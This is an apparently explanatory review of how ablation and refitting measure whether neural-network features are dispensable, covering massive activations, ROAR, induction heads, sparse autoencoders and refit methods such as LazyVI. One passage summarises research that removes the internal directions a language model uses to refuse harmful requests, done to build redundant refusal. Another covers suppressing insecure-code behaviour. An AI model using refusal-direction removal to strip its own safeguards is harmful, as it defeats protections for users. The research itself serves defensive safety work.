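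The size of the disagreement is much less certain than its direction. All of these results come from three seeds, and the ablation results varied much more between seeds than the retraining results did. The ratios are also fragile because the performance drops after retraining are so small. On the real haplotypes, that drop was 0.018 with a standard deviation of 0.0105. Moving it by one standard deviation in either direction would change the ratio from 16 to about 10 or 38.

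The cause also applies only to certain networks and tasks. Transformers, the networks behind most language models, usually normalise each position separately. Tian examined the code of 13 published sequence-labelling models and found only two with statistics that span the sequence. The advantage of sequence-wide statistics also shrinks when labels change often, because the overall share of each label then gives less information about any one position. With about ten label changes per sequence, leaving out the long-range blocks reduced performance by 0.169 with sequence-wide statistics and by 0.215 without them.

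Tian recommends checking an ablation result by training the network once more with per-position statistics and repeating the measurement. Tian considers retraining the better measure when the removed parts contain sequence-wide normalisation and retraining is practical, but does not rank the methods in general because they "answer different questions". Tian considers ablation the right choice when removing a component removes nothing else. Under that condition, ablation is a cleaner measure of the trained network, but it is still not a substitute for refitting. In the two-predictor regression, ablating X₁ removes nothing but X₁, yet it can increase the error far more than refitting without X₁ does.

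### Indispensable activations that a new model never develops

A similar disagreement appears in large language models. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) found that a few activations are thousands of times larger than the rest. The 7-billion-parameter model LLaMA2-7B has at most four of them among some 40,000 activations at a given layer for a short input. Setting those four to zero lowered average accuracy on five tests from 68.95 to 36.75 percent, while doing the same to four ordinary activations had no effect.

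Setting the four large activations to their means left accuracy at 68.94 percent, so they carry almost no information about the input and act as constants in the network. Sun and colleagues call them "indispensable bias terms", which fairly describes their role in the trained network.

They then trained a small GPT-2 model with an additional learned key and value in every attention head, so that it could get such a constant directly. The model performed as well as a standard GPT-2 and never developed the huge activations. This result is only indirectly comparable with the ablation result, because the two experiments used different models and the retrained one was given a substitute for the activations. The experiment shows that a model can do without the huge activations when it has another source for the constants they provide, but it did not test whether a model can do without those constants.

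Later work used larger models and no purpose-built substitute. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, trained 7-billion-parameter models from scratch with different kinds of normalisation. Two of the alternatives reduced the largest activation from 3,818 to 92 and 153, while perplexity, a measure of error in predicting text, was 10.0 instead of 10.1. The models still directed a large share of their attention to a few tokens. In an ordinary model, the huge activations help to produce this pattern, but these models had developed another way to produce it.

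The effect of ablation varies between models. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) reports that setting massive activations to zero made some models much worse and barely affected others, with no clear sign of which models would get worse.

### Removing pixels and retraining

For inputs, the best-known comparison comes from research on attribution methods for images. Researchers used to test such a method by deleting the highest-scoring pixels and measuring the fall in accuracy. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, objected that the fall might come from the strangeness of the altered images. (Sara Hooker, who led this work, is not the Hooker of Hooker and Mentch.) They proposed a test called ROAR, for "remove and retrain":

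1. Rank the pixels of every training and test image with the attribution method.
2. Replace the highest-ranked pixels, for example the top 50 percent, with the average colour.
3. Train a new network from random weights on the altered training images.
4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test images. The further accuracy falls, the better the attribution method scores.

They also ran the test with pixels chosen at random. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, their network classified 76.68 percent of the original images correctly. When they replaced 90 percent of the pixels without retraining, accuracy fell to 0.5 percent. When they retrained the network on images altered in the same way, accuracy reached 63.53 percent. Replacing the pixels therefore lowered accuracy by 76 percentage points under ablation and by 13 after retraining.

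Retraining adapts the network to images that are mostly one colour and lets the weights make better use of the pixels that remain. The comparison cannot separate these two benefits.

A smaller experiment in the same paper shows that retraining can matter even in a linear model. Sara Hooker and colleagues generated data with 16 features that all contained shared noise, but only four contained information about the label. They deleted the 12 uninformative features before the other four. Without retraining, accuracy soon fell, as if the deleted features had been important, but with retraining it did not fall until the informative features began to be deleted. A least-squares model gives weight to the uninformative features to subtract the shared noise from the informative ones. When some of the uninformative features are deleted, the old weights no longer cancel the noise, but retraining can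 find new weights for the remaining features that do.

In ROAR tests of real attribution methods, the three basic ones did no better than choosing pixels at random. Two methods that combine many noisy versions of the same scores did much better. Many researchers adopted ROAR, but the poor results for well-established methods led others to examine the test itself.

#### What ROAR rewards

Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, showed that a method's attributions can score better on ROAR without containing any more information about the network. They compared two ways of deleting half of each image in a dataset of bird photographs. A network retrained on images missing randomly scattered pixels was 71 percent accurate, and one retrained on images missing a single random rectangle was 28 percent accurate. A scattered pixel usually has neighbours of a similar colour,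 which the retrained network can use instead, whereas deleting a rectangle removes the neighbours too.

Blurring a map of attribution scores uses only the existing scores, so it cannot add information about what the network does. But it makes the deleted pixels form larger patches, which should improve the ROAR score anyway. Song and colleagues tested two kinds of blurring in 81 comparisons each. One improved the score in 76 comparisons and the other in 74, though the improvements were often small.

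In *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme*, Cai, Ardoin and colleagues (2025) identified a more general problem. An attribution method describes what the original network uses, but ROAR scores it on how well it finds everything that any network could use. If the original network does not use a duplicate of an important feature, an accurate attribution method gives the duplicate a low score. ROAR then leaves the duplicate in the image, the new network learns to use it, and the attribution method is rated poorly even though it described the original network correctly.

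Cai and colleagues also found a problem with negative scores. Suppose stripes are strong evidence for "zebra" and weaker evidence for "tiger". In a picture of a zebra, the stripes have high positive scores, so ROAR deletes them. In a picture of a tiger, they can have negative scores because they favour "zebra" over "tiger", so ROAR keeps them. Stripes then appear only in the tiger pictures, and a retrained network can use them to recognise tigers more easily. They prove that, under certain conditions, the deletion makes such shared features more informative.

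They propose several changes:

- Rank features by the size of their scores, ignoring the sign, so that strongly negative features also disappear.
- Keep the highest-scoring features and delete the rest. A good attribution method should then lead to high accuracy after retraining.
- Fine-tune the original network instead of training a new one, or fine-tune only its last layer, the classification head.

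Fine-tuning only the head on a tenth of the data for a tenth of the training passes makes the procedure about 100 times faster. It also prevents the earlier layers from learning to use features that the original network did not use.

In tests on three small image datasets, with 90 percent of the pixels removed, all three attribution methods did worse than random under ROAR. When the researchers kept the highest-scoring pixels instead, integrated gradients consistently came first, as they had expected from its theory. This agreement is weak evidence for the new tests, because nobody knows independently which attribution method is right. Integrated gradients later did little better than random on one larger network.

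These changes suit the evaluation of attribution methods, but they make the test less suitable for deciding whether a feature is dispensable. If a feature has a duplicate that the original network ignored, a refitted network can use the duplicate instead. This distorts a test of what the original network used, but it is also what makes the feature dispensable, so a refit should be free to find the duplicate. Keeping only the top features tests whether they are sufficient for good prediction, not whether they are necessary. Fine-tuning only the head falls between ablation and refitting, so if accuracy does not recover, a fuller refit might still succeed.

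### Fine-tuning with features held at zero

In all these cases ablation does more damage than retraining. *Learning from Negative Examples* (Enkhbayar, 2025) reports the opposite for an unwanted behaviour in language models, writing insecure code. A model wrote insecure code in 16.7 percent of its answers before fine-tuning, and in 76.7 percent after fine-tuning on examples of such code that carried explicit warnings not to use it.

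Enkhbayar looked for internal features related to this behaviour with a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into many directions, only a few of which are active at once. Holding four of the features at zero while the model wrote its answers left the rate of insecure code at 88 percent. Fine-tuning the model with those features held at zero reduced the rate to 0 percent, with a modest loss of general coding ability. Enkhbayar concludes that other parts of the network compensated for the ablation, and that only a change to the weights could remove the behaviour.

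The design does not support such a specific conclusion. The study did not compare the result with a model given the same fine-tuning without the features held at zero, so the fine-tuning alone might have removed the behaviour. This is plausible because training on secure code alone reduced the rate from 16.7 to 10 percent in another part of the study. The paper also does not describe the data for the final fine-tuning or give the number of answers tested. The behavioural experiments used Llama-3.2-3B, but the features came from Gemma-2-2B, and the paper does not explain how it applied one model's features to the other.

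The procedure resembles a refit because it changes the trained model's weights while the features are unavailable. Whether it measures the drop in performance that remains after refitting depends on the missing details about the data. If the data still contained insecure code, the result would suggest that the model needed these features to reproduce it. If it contained only secure code, the model was learning a new task, and the fall to 0 percent would be little evidence about the features.

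Chen and colleagues' experiment on image classifiers is a cleaner example of this type, because they retrained on the original task and, for comparison, deleted the same number of weights at random.

The best possible refit cannot have a higher loss on the fitting data than ablation with a constant. If a refit appears to do worse, the cause must be poor optimisation, a difference between the fitting data and the test data, or a change in the training objective. A changed objective may explain Enkhbayar's result.

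### Why the costs differ

Several different processes can push an ablation cost up or down, and each calls for a different check.

| Cause | Effect on ablation cost | How to check for it |
|---|---|---|
| Other features could replace the missing one, but the weights do not use them | Raises it | Refit and see how much of the loss disappears |
| The replacement value creates activations unlike those in training | Usually raises it | Try several replacement values with the weights unchanged |
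| Ablation also removes something that the rest of the network relies on | Raises it | Change the shared part, train again and repeat both measurements |
| Another component already supplies the same information | Lowers it | Ablate the components together |
| Later components offset part of the damage (self-repair) | Lowers it | Measure their contributions with and without the feature |

More than one cause can act at once. In LLaMA2-7B, the damage from setting the huge activations to zero came almost entirely from the choice of replacement value, since setting them to the mean instead removed the damage. In the ImageNet experiment, unfamiliar images and unadjusted weights both contributed. In Tian's networks, the effects of a severed path and unadjusted weights are hard to distinguish.

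Ahmad and colleagues point out that self-repair can make ablation underestimate a component's importance. Redundancy can have the same effect. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) proposes a way to find hidden backups. It measures the effect of ablating a unit in the intact network, measures it again after ablating the main components, and subtracts the first effect from the second. The difference is large for a dormant backup, which has little effect until the main components are gone, and small for an irrelevant unit, which has little effect either time.

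Neither process normally makes the error increase from ablation smaller than the increase from the best refit. In the earlier example of two identical predictors, replacing the first with its mean raises the squared error by 1 if the model uses only that predictor, and by 0.25 if both have a coefficient of 0.5. Refitting without the first predictor doesn't raise the error in either case.

If a network still predicts well after a researcher replaces a feature with a constant, the feature is dispensable, because the ablated network is itself a good model that doesn't use it. Self-repair does not weaken this conclusion, although it does weaken any claim that the feature contributed little to the original network. If the network predicts much worse after the ablation, this does not show whether the feature is dispensable.

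## Internal features can be rebuilt during refitting

If a researcher deletes the age column from a table and refits the model, the new model has no access to that column. But if a researcher deletes an internal feature, the network still receives the inputs it used to compute that feature, so it can learn to compute it elsewhere during refitting. A small increase in error after refitting may then mean that the task does not require the feature, or only that it does not require the unit that used to compute it.

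### How a spare unit takes over

Let X₁ and X₂ be independent inputs with mean zero and variance 1, and let the outcome be Y = X₁ + noise, where the noise is independent of both inputs and has variance v. A linear network with two hidden units makes the prediction a₁h₁ + a₂h₂, where h₁ and h₂ are weighted sums of the inputs. Suppose training has produced

h₁ = X₁ with a₁ = 1, and h₂ = 0.6X₁ + 0.8X₂ with a₂ = 0.

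Unit 1 carries the whole signal, unit 2 is spare, and the expected squared error is v.

Masking unit 1 holds its output at zero, so the network predicts zero for every case and its error rises by 1. The residual (outcome minus prediction) changes from pure noise to X₁ + noise.

Gradient descent, the usual way to train a network, repeatedly changes each weight in the direction that lowers the loss. It changes an output weight in proportion to the average product of the residual and the unit's value. For unit 2, this average was zero before masking and is now 0.6, so a₂ begins to grow.

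To follow the rest of the process, write unit 2 as h₂ = pX₁ + qX₂ and its output weight as a. The expected squared error is (1 − ap)² + a²q² + v. Moving downhill on half of this error changes the weights at these rates:

rate of a = p(1 − ap) − aq²

rate of p = a(1 − ap)

rate of q = −a²q

Once a is positive, p grows and q shrinks until unit 2 computes only a multiple of X₁. Throughout, a² − p² − q² stays at −1, so refitting ends at a ≈ 0.79, p ≈ 1.27 and q = 0. The product ap is then 1, and the network makes the same predictions as before the masking.

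| What may change after masking unit 1 | Rise in expected squared error |
|---|---|
| Nothing (ablation) | 1 |
| Only the output weight of unit 2 | 0.64 |
| All the weights of unit 2 | 0 |
| All the weights of unit 2, with X₁ deleted from the data | 1 |

The figure of 0.64 is the increase in error after refitting without h₁ in the two-predictor regression, where h₁ and h₂ have a correlation of 0.6. Fixed hidden units behave like columns in a table, but if the units can change, refitting can turn unit 2 into a replacement for unit 1.

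The network can therefore do without either unit, but not both. The same was true of the two identical predictors, but those were copies from the start, whereas here refitting creates the copy.

The takeover also depends on the values of p and a when refitting starts. If both were exactly zero, their rates of change would be zero too, and unit 2 would never learn the signal. If both were small, learning would begin slowly, and a short refit might end before the error had fallen much. In either case unit 1 would look indispensable, even though a good network exists without it.

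Linear networks can be a reasonable guide to how training distributes a signal, although practical networks are not linear. In *How are linear representations learned?*, Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026) derived exact solutions for how linear networks come to represent concepts as consistent directions. Networks with one smooth nonlinearity behaved similarly. Networks of ReLU units, which output zero when their input is negative, depended more on how the inputs were arranged and less on how the targets were arranged.

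Researchers delete internal features in three main ways, and a successful refit means something different in each case:

- **Masking a unit** tests whether the network needs that unit.
- **Removing a direction from a layer's activations** tests whether the layer has to represent the signal along that direction.
- **Changing the data or the objective so that a mechanism no longer lowers the loss** tests whether other abilities depend on the mechanism.

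### Masking a unit and keeping it masked

Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, found a similar takeover in a small transformer. Each sequence showed two labelled handwritten characters and then an unlabelled one, which the network had to label. The labels were random in every sequence, so the network could find the answer only in the sequence itself. After training, all eight attention heads in the second layer behaved to some extent like induction heads. Ablating the strongest one lowered accuracy by about 1 percentage point, and ablating any other single head had almost no effect.

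The researchers then trained the network from scratch with only one second-layer head active and the other seven masked throughout, and repeated this for each head. Each of these networks learned the task almost perfectly, but more slowly than the full network. The network can therefore do without any seven of these heads. But the experiment does not show that the task can be done without an induction head, because the remaining head could become one.

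The mask has to stay in place during refitting, because setting a weight to zero once only changes the starting point of the refit. In the linear example, suppose a researcher sets a₁ to zero once and then trains both units. At first a₁ grows at a rate of 1 and a₂ at only 0.6, so the zeroed unit recovers much of the signal.

In *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*, Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024) fine-tuned DistilBERT, a small language model, to find names in text, then zeroed the half of its neurons that responded most distinctively to place names. The model's F1 score, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1, fell from 0.937 to 0.034. Retraining the model for two passes through the training data raised the score to 0.915.

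The concept reappeared mainly in earlier layers. The neurons that acquired it had often responded to similar concepts before, much as unit 2 already overlapped with the signal. But Lo and colleagues zeroed the pruned neurons' weights before retraining and then tracked those neurons along with the others, so some of the recovery may have come from them. Their choice of neurons is also questionable, because in another model, DistilGPT2, zeroing a random half of the neurons did more damage than zeroing the half most associated with place names.

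Chen and colleagues kept the deleted weights at zero in their experiment on image classifiers by blocking gradient updates to those weights and resetting them to zero after each training step. The reset was necessary because their optimiser carries over momentum from earlier steps, which can move a weight even when its current gradient is zero.

The paper's results section describes a much larger lasting loss for two of the three networks than the 10 to 20 percent given in the abstract. When ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 lost the largest tenth of their weights, their accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to about 10 percent, the level of random guessing among ten categories, and stayed there through 20 epochs (passes through the data) of retraining.

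Chen and colleagues suggest that the networks may have lost too much capacity. But the networks recovered after losing any other tenth of their weights, so the number of missing weights cannot be the whole explanation. A network that stays at chance with nine-tenths of its weights available may have failed to train because its starting point was so damaged. Training a new network from random weights with the same mask would test this. Chen and colleagues also do not estimate how much the results vary between runs.

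### Removing a direction throughout training

Masking unit 1 in the linear example removes the direction in the hidden layer's activations along which only h₁ varies. A researcher could instead remove the direction along which h₁ and h₂ rise together, which changes the two activations to (h₁ − h₂)/2 and (h₂ − h₁)/2. If h₁ equals X₁ and refitting makes h₂ equal to −X₁, the activations after removal are still X₁ and −X₁, so the output layer still receives all of X₁.

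Removing one fixed direction therefore blocks only one way of representing the signal. To keep the signal out of the layer, the researcher would have to find and remove its new direction each time training moved it.

Coalson and Hong (2026), in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, did something similar, although they removed directions at every layer and fine-tuned existing models instead of training new ones. They wanted language models to have several independent ways of refusing harmful requests. They found a direction that a model needed in order to refuse, removed it while the model processed harmful requests, and trained the model to refuse without it. They then looked for another such direction, removed both, and trained the model again.

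The models learned to refuse by using new directions. The search required each direction to be linearly independent of the earlier ones, but a tiny difference was enough, so independence alone is weak evidence of a new mechanism. The fact that the models could learn to refuse while the old directions were unavailable is more informative. The training explicitly rewarded refusal, so the experiment shows a model can represent refusal in more than one way. It does not test what a model would lose without the ability to refuse.

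### Removing the reason to learn a mechanism

A researcher can also leave every unit and direction available but change the training so that a mechanism is no longer useful. Şahin and colleagues used this approach to test the claim in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) that induction heads play a major role in learning from examples in general.

They excluded a token from the loss if it and the token before it had appeared together earlier in the text, which was true of 31.7 percent of tokens. To control for training on fewer tokens, they trained another model with the same number excluded at random. After 5,000 steps, accuracy at repeating random sequences was 93.7 percent for the ordinary model, 93.5 percent with random exclusions, and 13.3 percent when the excluded tokens were those that repeated an earlier pair.

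In the ordinary model, 12 of the 128 attention heads at some point scored above 80 percent on a measure of attending to the token that a copying head should copy, compared with one head in the altered model. Part of the remaining tendency to attend to that token seems to come from the random initial weights. When the researchers gave an untrained network the activations from a trained network's early layer, which include information about each token's predecessor, the highest head score rose from 0.076 to 0.122.

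The altered objective stops rewarding copying and also penalises it. A token that continues a repeated pair never counts towards the loss, so copying in this way is always wrong on the tokens that do count, and the model can lower its loss by avoiding repetition. In the model trained with this objective, six of the ten heads that best found the token to copy made that token less likely, compared with two in the ordinary model.

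When none of the examples in the prompt had the same answer as the question, the altered model averaged 22.1 percent on the 34 tasks and the ordinary model 15.1 percent. Avoiding words already in the prompt helps on such questions, so the altered model's higher score may not mean that it learns better from examples. The near-equal scores on the standard prompts are better evidence that the ability to learn from examples can develop without much copying.

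Whether a model can do without copying therefore depends on the task. After 5,000 steps, the altered model's loss on held-out text was 3.76, compared with 2.67 for the ordinary model and 2.70 for the model with random exclusions. Copying clearly helps to predict ordinary text, but the gap does not measure how much worse a model would do after refitting without copying, because the altered model was not trained to minimise this loss.

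*Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) makes induction heads less useful in a different way, by building a copying component into the network. In models with 1.7 billion parameters, the rest of the network then formed 4 induction heads, compared with 13 to 15 in ordinary models, and the models copied better than the ordinary ones. Similarly, massive activations disappeared in a model that had another source of constants. The copying result shows that a network needs fewer induction heads if another component does the copying, but not how well the network would perform without copying.

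#### An early example: class-selective units

Some units in an image classifier respond much more strongly to one category of image than to the others. Earlier researchers ablated these units to see whether they mattered and reached conflicting conclusions. *Selectivity considered harmful* (Leavitt and Morcos, 2020) argues that ablation cannot show whether a network needs to learn such units, because it removes them only after the network has trained with them.

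They measured a unit's selectivity as

(response to its strongest category − mean response to the others) / (sum of the two).

Selectivity is 0 for a unit that responds equally to all categories and 1 for a unit that responds to only one. They then trained networks with a penalty on average selectivity, using 20 seeds for each penalty strength.

For ResNet-18 on Tiny ImageNet, a moderate penalty lowered average selectivity from 0.35 to 0.22 and raised accuracy from 51.6 to 53.6 percent. Even at a selectivity of 0.12, accuracy was statistically indistinguishable from that of the ordinary network. On CIFAR-10, a similar network lost only about 2 percentage points of accuracy when its selectivity was close to zero.

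A network could reduce the selectivity of individual units, as the penalty requires, while a weighted sum of those units remained selective. Leavitt and Morcos therefore searched each layer for the most selective weighted sums. These were more selective than the individual units, but their selectivity also fell as the penalty increased, so the networks had not moved all of their selectivity into combinations of units.

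In the last two convolutional layers, however, the highest selectivity found hardly changed. The output layer, which the penalty did not cover, has to be selective because it outputs the category. The experiment therefore shows that a network can work with much less selectivity in most of its layers, but not that it can work without information about the categories.

### Recognising the same feature in another network

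In the linear example, unit 1 computed X₁ and had an output weight of 1. After refitting, unit 2 computes 1.27X₁ and has an output weight of 0.79. Most people would call this the same feature, since only its position and scale have changed. In a large network, a researcher can't tell whether two features are the same by looking at a few weights. To claim that a refitted network lacks a feature, the researcher needs a rule for matching features between networks. The lasso doesn't require such a rule because its predictors are named columns.

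The units of two separately trained networks have no natural correspondence, but researchers can compare how the networks respond to the same inputs. Dolgova, Sanyal and Stich (2026), in *Do Unlearning Algorithms Learn the Right Features?*, used this approach to study unlearning methods, which try to remove the influence of some training examples with less computation than retraining. They deleted 20 percent of an image dataset, then compared networks that had unlearned those images with networks retrained on the rest.

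They matched features as follows:

1. Train or unlearn 20 networks with each method, using different seeds.
2. Show all the networks the same images, and find the main patterns of variation in each network's final internal activations.
3. Group similar patterns across networks with the same training procedure, and treat each group as one feature.
4. Measure how closely each feature matches the best corresponding pattern in any network of the other set.

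They compared sets of networks because a feature may appear with one seed and not another. Under their rule, a feature counts as present if it has a good match in any one of the 20 networks, so it is relatively hard for a feature to count as missing.

The retrained networks lacked some features of the networks trained on all the data and had some new ones, and the two differences were similar in size. Dolgova and colleagues prove that deleting even a tiny part of the data can have this effect. In their construction, one input is a shortcut that always predicts the label, which is +1 or −1, and the product of two other inputs is a second signal. If the part to be deleted is 1 percent of the data, the product equals −0.99 times the label in that part and 0.01 times the label elsewhere.

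Averaged over all the data, the second signal cancels out, so the network learns only the shortcut. Without that 1 percent, the product always has the same sign as the label. The retrained network learns to use the product, and the shortcut eventually becomes negligible by comparison. A refitted network may therefore differ from the base model by more than what was deleted. This proof concerns deleted data, but the spare unit in the linear example also had to learn something it had not computed before.

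The matched features seem to affect what the networks can do. Dolgova and colleagues froze each network and trained a new output layer to recognise flowers. Accuracy averaged 90.3 percent for the retrained networks and 75.5 percent for networks from the unlearning method whose networks lacked the most of the retrained networks' features. For another unlearning method, adding the missing features back recovered most of the lost accuracy, but adding random features did not.

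#### One network, several sets of features

Interpretability researchers often identify features with sparse autoencoders, which are small networks that also need training. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of autoencoders on the same activations from the same language model, changing only the random seed. They paired each feature in one autoencoder with a feature in the other to maximize the average similarity. They counted a feature as shared if the weights that detect it and the weights that write it back gave the same pairing, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 (1 means an identical direction).

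By this standard, the two autoencoders for Pythia 160M, a small language model, shared 42 percent of their roughly 32,000 features, and the two for Llama 3 8B shared 30 percent of about 131,000. Many of the unshared features had clear interpretations, so they were not simply noise. Longer training increased the overlap, and larger autoencoders decreased it. Another type of autoencoder, which penalises the sum of the activations, gave more consistent results. Paulo and Belrose attribute the differences between seeds to the non-convexity of the training problem.

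The language model was identical in each comparison. If a researcher trains one autoencoder on a base model and another on a refitted model, most features could therefore appear to be missing even if refitting changed nothing. Training two autoencoders on the base model and comparing them would show how much mismatch to expect.

Features that fail to match may also matter less than one would expect from how many there are. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 autoencoders on GPT-2 and found that a feature reappeared in about 75 percent of the other runs on average, though some appeared in almost every run and others in almost none. Removing the unstable features damaged the model's predictions much less than removing a quarter as many stable ones. The unstable features of different runs also covered much the same region of the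 activation space, even though their individual directions differed.

This suggests comparing whole subspaces instead of single directions. If two units carry X₁ and X₂ in one network, and X₁ + X₂ and X₁ − X₂ in another, no unit in the first has an exact match in the second. But both pairs contain the same information, and an output layer can make the same predictions from either.

Autoencoders that perform similarly do not necessarily have matching features. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compares autoencoders trained on different amounts of data with a reference trained on 500 million tokens. An autoencoder trained on 5 million tokens reconstructed the activations nearly as well as the reference, but only 2 percent of its features passed a strict matching test. With 50 million tokens, 29 percent passed.

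They also prove that, with enough data, two such autoencoders will converge to the same features if both have the same underlying objective, training approaches the best solution, and all the best solutions contain the same features, apart from their order. The lasso usually meets similar conditions. A sparse autoencoder's training is not guaranteed to reach the best solution, and the best solutions may not all contain the same features.

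## Where refitting a network can be made convex or cheap

A lasso refit usually takes seconds and reaches the lowest possible penalised loss, whereas retraining a network can take days and may end at a different solution each time. Researchers have made network refits more like lasso refits in several ways, mostly by limiting what the refit can change. Holding more of the trained network fixed makes more of the lasso's theory apply, but it also means the refit can find fewer substitutes for the missing feature.

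### Refitting only the last layer

Most image and text classifiers end with a readout, a layer that computes each category's score as a weighted sum of the previous layer's features. If a researcher freezes the earlier layers, those features become fixed columns in a table, and fitting the readout is an ordinary regression problem.

Wong, Santurkar and Mądry (2021), in *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks*, did this to make networks easier to inspect. They replaced each network's readout with a sparse one, which they fitted with the elastic net. This method adds a penalty on squared coefficients to the lasso's penalty. With squared-error loss, it minimises

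(1/2N) Σᵢ (yᵢ − β₀ − xᵢᵀβ)² + λ[α Σⱼ |βⱼ| + ½(1 − α) Σⱼ βⱼ²],

where xᵢ contains the last-layer features of case i, N is the number of cases, and α sets the balance between the two penalties. The problem is convex, and if α is below 1 it has a unique solution even when two features are identical.

The image classifier, a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, has 2,048 last-layer features, but about 20 per category were enough for an accurate readout. The sparse readout chosen for further study classified 72.2 percent of images correctly, compared with 74.0 percent for the original. The solver fitted readouts for a range of penalties within hours on one graphics processor.

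The Next-Door test needs little change here. The researcher would fix one feature's weights at zero, refit the readout at the same penalty and test whether the error rises. On ImageNet each feature has a separate weight for every category, so deleting a feature means fixing all of its weights at zero. The cross-validation should use images that the network has never trained on, because the frozen features were already fitted to the training images.

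Wong and colleagues measured necessity by ablation instead. Their sparse ImageNet readout was still 69.8 percent accurate with only the ten highest-weighted features for each category, and 10.8 percent accurate with only the other features. They concluded that the top features were necessary. But once those features are removed, a sparse readout has few nonzero weights left, and refitting it could bring in features whose weights the penalty had set to zero.

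In their results for a language model that classifies film reviews as positive or negative, the sparse readout's accuracy fell from 90.4 to 50.9 percent, about the level of guessing, without its five highest-weighted features. The original readout, which uses the same frozen features, lost 0.2 percentage points without its own top five. Making a readout sparse can therefore make its features look more necessary.

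Even if the refitted readout predicts badly without a unit, retraining the earlier layers might rebuild what the unit computed, as in the network with one spare hidden unit described above.

### Refitting a linear approximation

Gao and colleagues allow every weight in the network to change, but they use a linear approximation to decide how. Their method, LazyVI, estimates the importance of an input variable as follows:

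1. Train the network on all the variables.
2. Replace the variable with its mean, and record the ablated network's error rᵢ on each training case.
3. For each case, compute the gradient gᵢ, which lists how fast the ablated network's prediction changes as each weight changes.
4. Find the change in weights ω that minimises

Σᵢ (rᵢ − gᵢᵀω)² + λ Σₖ ωₖ².

5. Add ω to the trained weights, and use held-out data to compare the new network's error without the variable to the original network's error with it.

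Step 4 is a ridge regression, which is linear regression with a penalty on squared coefficients. It uses the gradients to predict the ablated network's errors, and then makes the weight change that should cancel them. The problem is convex and has a unique solution. (The paper's formula averages the squared errors instead of adding them up, but its proof uses the sum, which affects how large λ should be.)

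The guarantee for LazyVI has four main conditions:

- The network's width grows at least in proportion to √n, where n is the number of training cases. This keeps the network close to its linear approximation when the weights change.
- The penalty λ grows in proportion to √n.
- The gradients can represent the correction that the ablated network needs.
- Extreme noise values are rare.

Under these conditions, the typical distance between the refitted network's predictions and the best predictions without the variable shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/4). The error in the estimated importance depends on the square of this distance, so it shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/2) and halves when the amount of data quadruples. The estimate is also approximately normal in large samples, so a researcher can calculate a confidence interval.

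In one simulation, Gao and colleagues generated 100 datasets of 1,000 cases, with a yes-or-no outcome and four variables, two of them irrelevant. Intervals from LazyVI and from full retraining both contained the true importance about as often as they should. LazyVI took 0.6 seconds on average, compared with 7.5 for retraining. Coverage improved with wider networks. Linearising the network around random weights instead of trained ones made the estimates much less accurate and more variable, so LazyVI depends on starting close to a good solution.

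#### What a linear approximation cannot learn

LazyVI uses gradients as fixed columns, just as a sparse readout uses last-layer features. LazyVI has many more columns, one for each weight, but the refit still cannot create new ones.

This limit affects the network with a spare unit. The spare unit's output weight starts at zero, so the gradients for its input weights are also zero. A linearised refit can therefore adjust only the output weight, which leaves the squared error at least 0.64 higher. Ordinary training can remove the whole increase because the gradients change during training.

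The same problem can arise when the missing feature is an input. Suppose X₂ is an exact copy of X₁, both have mean zero, and a one-unit network predicts

a × max(0, w₁X₁ + w₂X₂ − 1),

with a = 1, w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 0. Replacing X₁ with its mean makes the sum inside the brackets −1 for every case, so the unit is always off. A small change to any weight leaves it off, every gradient is zero, and LazyVI changes nothing. X₁ then looks as important as it does under ablation, although a network with w₂ = 1 would predict perfectly well without it.

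A wide network usually has other units that remain on, so it is unlikely to fail so completely. The condition that the gradients can represent the correction also rules out both examples. But a researcher cannot check this condition directly without knowing the best possible predictions without the variable, and those predictions are what the refit is supposed to estimate. As with other refits of networks, a low estimate is therefore better evidence than a high one, because a high estimate may only mean that the network needed to learn something new.

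### Continuing from the trained weights

A warm start continues ordinary training from the trained weights after the feature is removed. Gao and colleagues tried this briefly on a network that recognises handwritten digits, deleting pixels at random. A single training step from the old weights gave nearly the same accuracy as full retraining and was five times faster.

Sun and Raskutti (2024), in *Reliable and Scalable Variable Importance Estimation via Warm-Start and Early Stopping*, developed the idea into a general method that also works for boosted decision trees. They train the full model on three quarters of the data and keep the rest for measuring importance. They then replace the chosen variable with its mean, set aside a quarter of the training data for validation, and continue training the model on the remainder. Training stops when the validation loss has not improved for a set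 number of passes through the data. The estimated importance is the difference in squared error between the full model and the further-trained model on the data kept for measurement.

Early stopping saves time and limits overfitting. It has much the same effect as the penalty in LazyVI, since both keep the new weights close to the old ones.

#### The wide-network assumption

The guarantee relies on the neural tangent kernel, which measures how much a training step on one case changes the prediction for another. In a wide enough network, this kernel hardly changes during training, so the network's predictions change almost as a linear model's would. Sun and Raskutti prove that if training of such a network stops at the right time, the squared distance between its predictions and the best predictions without the variable shrinks at least as fast as N^(−1/2), where N is the sample size.

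The theorem does not specify how wide the network must be for a given sample. The theoretical stopping time also depends on unknown quantities, such as the noise level and the function the refit estimates, so the practical method uses validation data instead.

The guarantee applies when the kernel hardly changes, so the network learns few new features. Outside this setting, a warm start can still rebuild a missing feature, as it does in the network with a spare unit, but the theorem no longer guarantees an accurate estimate. The stopping rule may also end training too soon if the substitute develops slowly at first. In the one-unit network with a copied input, every gradient is zero, so no amount of further training would change the weights.

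#### Accuracy and time

In simulations with a known linear relationship and 5,000 cases, the warm start stayed accurate as the correlation between two predictors increased, while mean ablation increasingly overestimated importance. With 100 variables, the warm start was about as precise as LazyVI and considerably faster. LazyVI was slow because it chooses its penalty by cross-validation, which takes a long time on a sample this large.

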